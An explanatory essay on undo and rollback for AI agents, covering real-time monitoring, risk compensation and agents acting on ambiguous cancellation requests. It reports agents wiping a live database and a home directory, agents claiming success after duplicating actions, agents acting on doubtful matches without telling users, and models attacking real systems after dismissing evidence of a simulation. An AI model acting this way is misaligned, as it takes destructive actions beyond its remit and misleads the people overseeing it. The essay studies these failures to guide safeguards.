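Companies already have software that alerts them when a program crashes or slows down, but it misses many of an agent's mistakes. AAIF notes that an agent can finish without any reported error and still have used the wrong tool or out-of-date data.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025), a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes monitoring the agent's behaviour instead. Software would follow the agent's actions as they happen, flag unusual ones, and either stop the agent or alert a person. The amount of monitoring should depend on how much harm a failure could do, how easily somebody could reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has, for example to choose its own tools or remember past sessions. Because no single check catches everything, the report recommends checking before actions, during them and across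 several steps.

The last of these is probably the most useful addition to undo, because an error that looks reasonable at one step may become obvious after ten steps. For example, software that monitored the shop's agent could flag the fifth new supplier in an hour, even if each one looked plausible.

However, the report classifies reversibility rather coarsely. It lists deleting data as irreversible and acting through outside services with "conditional reversibility" as reversible. Railway's volumes fit neither label, because until April 2026 a deletion could be undone for 48 hours if it was made on the website, but not at all if it was made through a program. Whoever sets up a monitor needs to know how long the window lasts, because an alert after it closes comes too late to undo the action. Where there is no window, the check has to come before the action.

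The report warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that badly adjusted alerts may overwhelm people, which would recreate approval fatigue in another form. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), by the report's lead author and a colleague, argues that companies still lack mature tools for monitoring agents. Partnership on AI has since found that the software behind today's agents doesn't consistently produce the records needed for monitoring.

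Monitoring takes less computation if a simple check runs on everything and a thorough one runs only on what looks risky. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this method to cut the extra computation required by one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%. They recommend that companies monitor high-stakes agents more closely than, say, agents that summarise meetings.

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta reportedly exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anybody caught it. That would be quick enough to recover a deleted Railway volume today, but it is far too slow for a leak.

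### The agent's own report

The agent is sometimes the first to notice its mistake. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database. The agent ran a tool that compares database designs and empties a temporary database before using it. The agent mistakenly gave the tool the live database's address, and the tool wiped all 22 tables.

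Within minutes, the agent stopped to check for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild part of the site. Again, this is one person's account. Reporting the damage quickly couldn't have prevented the loss, but it left the developer almost all of whatever recovery window there was.

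A user can't count on such a report, though, because the agent has to recognise the mistake first, and agents seldom volunteer doubts after they have acted. Li's agents, for example, usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action. Asking the agent to list any errors at the end of a task takes little effort and occasionally helps, but an empty list isn't evidence that the work is right.

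An agent that reports its mistake honestly can also be wrong about what to do next. Replit responded to Lemkin's case by having its agent search the company's documentation before answering questions about recovery. That should help, but users would still do better to check the recovery page themselves, or ask the company that holds the data, before accepting that the data is gone.

They should also stop the agent before it attempts a repair. Abdelwahab observes that a person who has made a serious mistake tends to stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a case in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo its own error.

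## Taking more risk because undo exists

Undo can do some harm if people and agents make more mistakes because they rely on it, even if the recovery window is long enough to catch most mistakes. *Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) describes this problem in word processors. Undo encourages people to try things they would otherwise avoid, which is fine as long as it works. If it works 99% of the time, people get used to it, and in the other 1% some will lose work they would never have risked without it.

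Dix and colleagues claim that an imperfect undo leads to some permanent losses of its own, even if it prevents many more. They don't conclude that people would be better off without undo.

Their first example is Microsoft Word 5.1, which could undo only the latest change to a document. A user who accidentally deleted some text could switch from normal view to page layout view and still undo the deletion. But if she switched to outline view before noticing the mistake, the undo command was greyed out. She had little reason to expect the two view changes to affect undo differently.

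Word 6 fixed this and let users undo up to 100 steps. It kept undone steps on a list so users could redo them, but cleared the list when they made a new change. In Dix and colleagues' second example, a user scrolls too far down the undo menu and undoes everything, back to a blank page. As she reaches for the redo button, her hand touches the space bar. Word treats the space as a new change and clears the list, so she loses up to 100 steps of work.

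Dix and colleagues suggested asking for confirmation after a large undo. For files, saving the current version before each rollback, as Hermes does, is better because the user doesn't have to answer a question.

Both examples show how undo can fail people who trust it, but Dix and colleagues didn't measure whether undo made anyone less careful. Most research on whether safeguards have this effect is about traffic.

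### The dispute over risk compensation

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risk because they believe a safeguard is in place. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers do this, based on a study of the safety equipment that the United States had required in cars since the 1960s. Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that Peltzman concluded the rules had not reduced road deaths and had shifted some of the danger from drivers to pedestrians. He assumed that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as speed. A seat belt makes fast driving less dangerous, so a rational driver goes faster. His theory doesn't predict how much faster, and the driver may still be safer than before.

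Gerald Wilde went further in 1982, claiming that people compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and change their behaviour until the two match. A safety measure would then have no lasting effect unless it changed how much risk people accept. His supporters point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while drivers were careful, then returned to their earlier level within about a year.

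Later evidence is hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory but fits a smaller effect. Vrolix reports that casualties among car drivers fell by 23% after Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. The researchers warned that something else might have caused the increases. A 1984 study of American safety standards also found some extra risk to pedestrians and cyclists, but far too little to cancel the benefit to people in cars. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the whole concept, says that Peltzman's own results have since proved wrong.

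Experiments on individuals also give mixed results. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment in which researchers asked people who never wore seat belts to wear them. With belts on, these people drove faster and followed other cars more closely than without them. The article still concludes that protection does more good than harm. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* cites one study in which helmets didn't affect cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet.

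The most worrying result for undo comes from Gamble and Walker's *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016). They fitted an eye tracker to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told participants that the headgear was only for eye tracking. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in laboratory tests where it offered no protection. If undo works the same way, an owner who knows she can restore her files might also be less careful with emails, which she can't take back.

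A safety measure can also make people more careful. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers who chose their own target for one safe habit and then also used their turn signals and seat belts more. They think this happened because the drivers had a choice. But the effect may not carry over to agents. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules for an agent blocked less of its overreach than people who didn't.

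### When people compensate

Risk compensation doesn't happen with every safeguard. In a 2000 lecture, James Hedlund reviewed the evidence and proposed four conditions that affect whether it occurs. The table gives Vrolix's summary of these conditions and applies them to undo.

| Condition | People won't compensate if | Undo for an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | They don't notice the safeguard | Users notice a rewind menu but not a hidden backup |
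| Effect | It doesn't affect them | Mistakes seem less serious |
| Motivation | They have no reason to change | Users want to answer fewer prompts and finish sooner |
| Control | Somebody tightly controls their behaviour | A shop owner can turn prompts off, but a company may forbid its staff to do so |

All four conditions suggest that a shop owner with a rewind menu is likely to compensate.

Undo probably affects risk-taking more as antilock brakes do than as airbags do. Vrolix cites several studies in which drivers compensated more for measures that prevent accidents, such as antilock brakes, than for measures that make accidents less harmful, such as airbags. Undo makes mistakes less harmful, which is a reason to expect people to take less extra risk with it. But one explanation for the difference is that drivers feel better brakes working every day, whereas few ever see their airbag inflate,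 and people who use undo see it work all the time.

### Agents act more when they can undo the action

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on agents. The study gave agents requests that might refer to more than one record. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search shows one reservation but reports two matches, so the agent could easily cancel the wrong person's flight.

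Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act on such a request if it has seen that only one record fits, if it has asked the user, or if it tells the user about its doubt while the action can still be undone. With a working undo, the agent could therefore cancel the reservation it sees, as long as it promptly tells the user that there is another one.

In most of their tests, the description of the cancellation tool stated that the action was permanent. For 13 agents, they also ran a version in which the description stated that the action could be undone at any time, and they gave the agent a tool for undoing it. They tried this with three kinds of task, running each agent about 80 times on each:

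- **Both matches listed, after a clear request.** The user first asked the agent to cancel a reservation that only one record fitted, and then Sophia Silva's. Four of the 13 agents acted on the ambiguous request in at least 99% of runs even when cancellation was permanent. Four of the other nine acted more often when it was reversible, by 21 to 44 percentage points.
- **Only the first match shown.** The search tool's description warned that it returned only one match. Nine agents acted in at least 94% of runs when cancellation was permanent. The others were Mistral Large 3 (36%), Llama 4 Maverick (40%), Kimi K2.5 (60%) and GLM-5 (71%). Three of these four rose by 29 to 38 points when it was reversible.
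- **A second match counted but not shown.** Twelve agents acted in at least some runs when cancellation was reversible. Eleven of the 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs.

Some agents acted much more often in the reversible version, but those that already acted almost every time had little room to increase. Besides adding undo, the reversible version removed a warning that the action was permanent, so some agents may have acted more because the warning was gone, not because they were relying on undo.

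Acting more often would have been reasonable if the agents had told the user they were unsure. They mostly didn't, so a user could easily have missed the chance to undo the action.

The newest models in the paper, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, weren't part of this test. When cancellation was permanent and the search count included a second match, they looked up that match every time and never acted without asking. With a reversible action, they might be less careful, or they might act and tell the user about the other match.

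An earlier test is only weak evidence about models in general. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 now-old models for 30 human biases, including risk compensation. GPT-4o scored 0.29 for risk compensation on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias. The models chose answers to questions about management decisions, so their scores may reveal little about how an agent uses its tools.

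### Users and developers have their own reasons

An agent doesn't bear the consequences of its mistakes, so its behaviour depends mainly on its training and on what it reads about the action. If that information is wrong, it may take risks that nobody intended. For example, some models attacked real systems after dismissing evidence that they weren't in a simulation.

Users might review an agent's actions less if they know they can undo them. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often, but they may simply have learned what it does well, so this isn't good evidence of risk compensation. If undo did make users check less, they would notice fewer errors in time to reverse them, and undo would become less effective as they relied on it more.

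Developers might respond by tolerating more errors, which is closer to moral hazard because somebody else may bear the consequences. Chan and colleagues argue that if rollbacks were readily available, developers would have less reason to build good oversight into their agents and users would have less reason to monitor them. Whoever runs the rollback system would then have to deal with the resulting errors.

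Bhatia and Neuman (2026) explain in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* how undo could lead developers to accept more risk. Suppose an agent acts only when it is at least 95% confident that it has understood the user, and otherwise asks. Users complain about the questions. If the software can reverse most mistakes automatically, the developer may lower the threshold to 80%. The agent then seems faster and less annoying, which benefits the developer, but other people have to deal with the extra mistakes and rollbacks.

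Neither paper offers data. Bhatia and Neuman call their version a hypothesis and say that nobody has measured the effect. The worry is still plausible, because developers can easily count the prompts that annoy users but may never hear about a mistake that a user silently corrected.

The people harmed may also be unable to undo the harm. In Peltzman's theory, the seat belt protects the driver who speeds up but not the pedestrian. Similarly, the shop owner can restore her spreadsheet after a careless run, but a customer can't regain their privacy after the agent sends their address to a stranger.

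### More risk can be worth taking

An agent that acts more often because it can undo its actions may be doing what its user wants. If it can cancel a reservation, tell the user it was unsure, and restore the reservation in seconds if needed, that could be better than waiting overnight for an answer. In Peltzman's theory, the faster driver also gains something, such as a shorter journey.

Undo also lets an agent try actions that would otherwise be too dangerous. STRATUS, for example, solved far more cloud repair problems when it undid each failed attempt before trying again. A test that counted only failed attempts would make undo look harmful, because an agent that tries more repairs will also fail more often.

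The cost model can show how many extra errors it would take to cancel the benefit. Asking first and relying on undo cost the same when the error rate with undo, p₁, is:

p₁ = [c − v + p₀(1 − d)L] ÷ [qr + (1 − q)L]

The table keeps the original example's values. The error rate when the agent asks first, p₀, is 1%. A prompt takes five seconds and catches 20% of errors, a later check takes one second, and reversing an error takes ten minutes.

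| Errors noticed and reversed in time (q) | Break-even error rate if an uncorrected error wastes 1 hour | If it wastes 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.2% | 31% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| 60% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 39% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

If the owner reverses 90% of errors in time, the agent can make more than three times as many before undo becomes the worse choice. In the bottom row, which uses the share of faults that programmers caught in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, an increase of about a third makes undo worse. The agent can also make more errors while the owner catches fewer. If the owner relaxes and catches 60% instead of 90%, undo becomes the worse choice before the error rate doubles.

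The table assumes that every error does the same harm, so it doesn't show the problem Dix and colleagues described. Suppose that out of 100 errors, 99 waste an hour each and one wastes 50 hours. Undo recovers all the time lost to the 99 but can't fix the other one. The 100 errors then waste 149 hours without undo and 50 hours with it. Even though undo fixes 99% of the errors, its benefit disappears if the total number of errors rises about threefold. This assumes that both kinds of error increase together, as they might if people became less careful about everything.

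These calculations can't predict how much risk people or agents will take. Zhao and colleagues' percentages come from requests designed to be ambiguous, so they can't simply replace the error rate in the model.

### Stating what undo covers

Software can discourage misplaced confidence by stating what an undo will restore, how long it will remain available, and which external effects it won't reverse. Listing those effects can also help prevent repeated payments. The Word 5.1 user would have been more careful if the program had warned her that the outline view would disable undo.

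Hedlund's visibility condition suggests that people wouldn't take more risk because of an undo they didn't know about. But hiding the undo would be a poor remedy. PocketOS's customers spent a weekend rebuilding their bookings because its founder didn't know that Railway had another copy of the data.

Agents also need accurate information, and where they find it may matter. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a note in the search results warned that other reservations might also match. The three newest models acted without asking in 3% to 14% of runs with this note. When only the tool's description mentioned this possibility, they did so in 38% to 81%. The test was about missing records, not undo, but it suggests that a warning such as "cancellation becomes final on Friday" may work better in the reservation the agent reads than in the tool's description. Even that may not be enough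 for weaker models, since most of the earlier agents acted without asking wherever the warning appeared.

### Requiring disclosure

An agent that acts on a doubtful assumption should tell the user while there is still time to undo the action. When cancellation was permanent and the search count included a second match, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after it had cancelled a reservation that nobody could restore.

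Agents often don't report their uncertainty, so the software around them should report some of it. If a search returns two matches and the agent acts on one without looking at the other, the software can add a notice to the agent's report. Bhatia and Neuman also propose a short summary of what the agent completed, what the software undid, what is still pending and what is irreversible. They point out that most logs are designed for investigators, who may read them months later, and don't help a user who has to decide quickly.

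A notice after a reversible action would let the agent keep working, but too many notices would cause the same fatigue as too many prompts. Making the agent ask about everything would also be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorise, and to ask if more than one record fits. This cut the share of runs in which the earlier agents acted on a counted second match from 54% to 9%. But with the instruction, 16 of the 36 agents acted on at most a quarter of clear requests.

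### Keeping a record of rollbacks

To counter moral hazard, Bhatia and Neuman propose permanently recording every rollback, even if it restored everything. They compare this to aviation safety programmes, which record near misses. A rollback would lower the reputation of the agent that made it necessary, so other systems would trust that agent less.

A record of reversals seems useful. If the shop's software has reversed 30 invoices this month and three last month, the owner should know, even if her accounts are now correct. The record would also help researchers find out whether agents make more mistakes when undo is available.

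The penalty is more doubtful, because an agent or developer that loses reputation with every rollback has a reason to leave mistakes in place. Agents that experiment safely would also look worse than agents that never check their work. Chan and colleagues note that confidential reporting in aviation can make companies less reluctant to report incidents. A fairer system would count experiments run in a disposable copy separately from mistakes that reached real records, and would penalise an agent more for concealing an error than for reporting and reversing one.

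The insurance terms that Chan and colleagues suggest for rollbacks might encourage the shop owner to check more carefully, but they wouldn't affect a developer who had lowered the agent's confidence threshold. Chan and colleagues also ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on how reliable the agent is. This would put more pressure on the developer, although it could leave the users of the worst agents without undo.

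Hedlund's fourth condition suggests a simpler remedy for actions that undo doesn't cover, which is to limit what people and agents can do. If the bank refuses any payment by the agent above $500, the limit works however confident the owner feels about her checkpoints. Undo doesn't cover those payments, so its success so far is a poor reason to raise the limit, though she may be tempted to after a few months without trouble.
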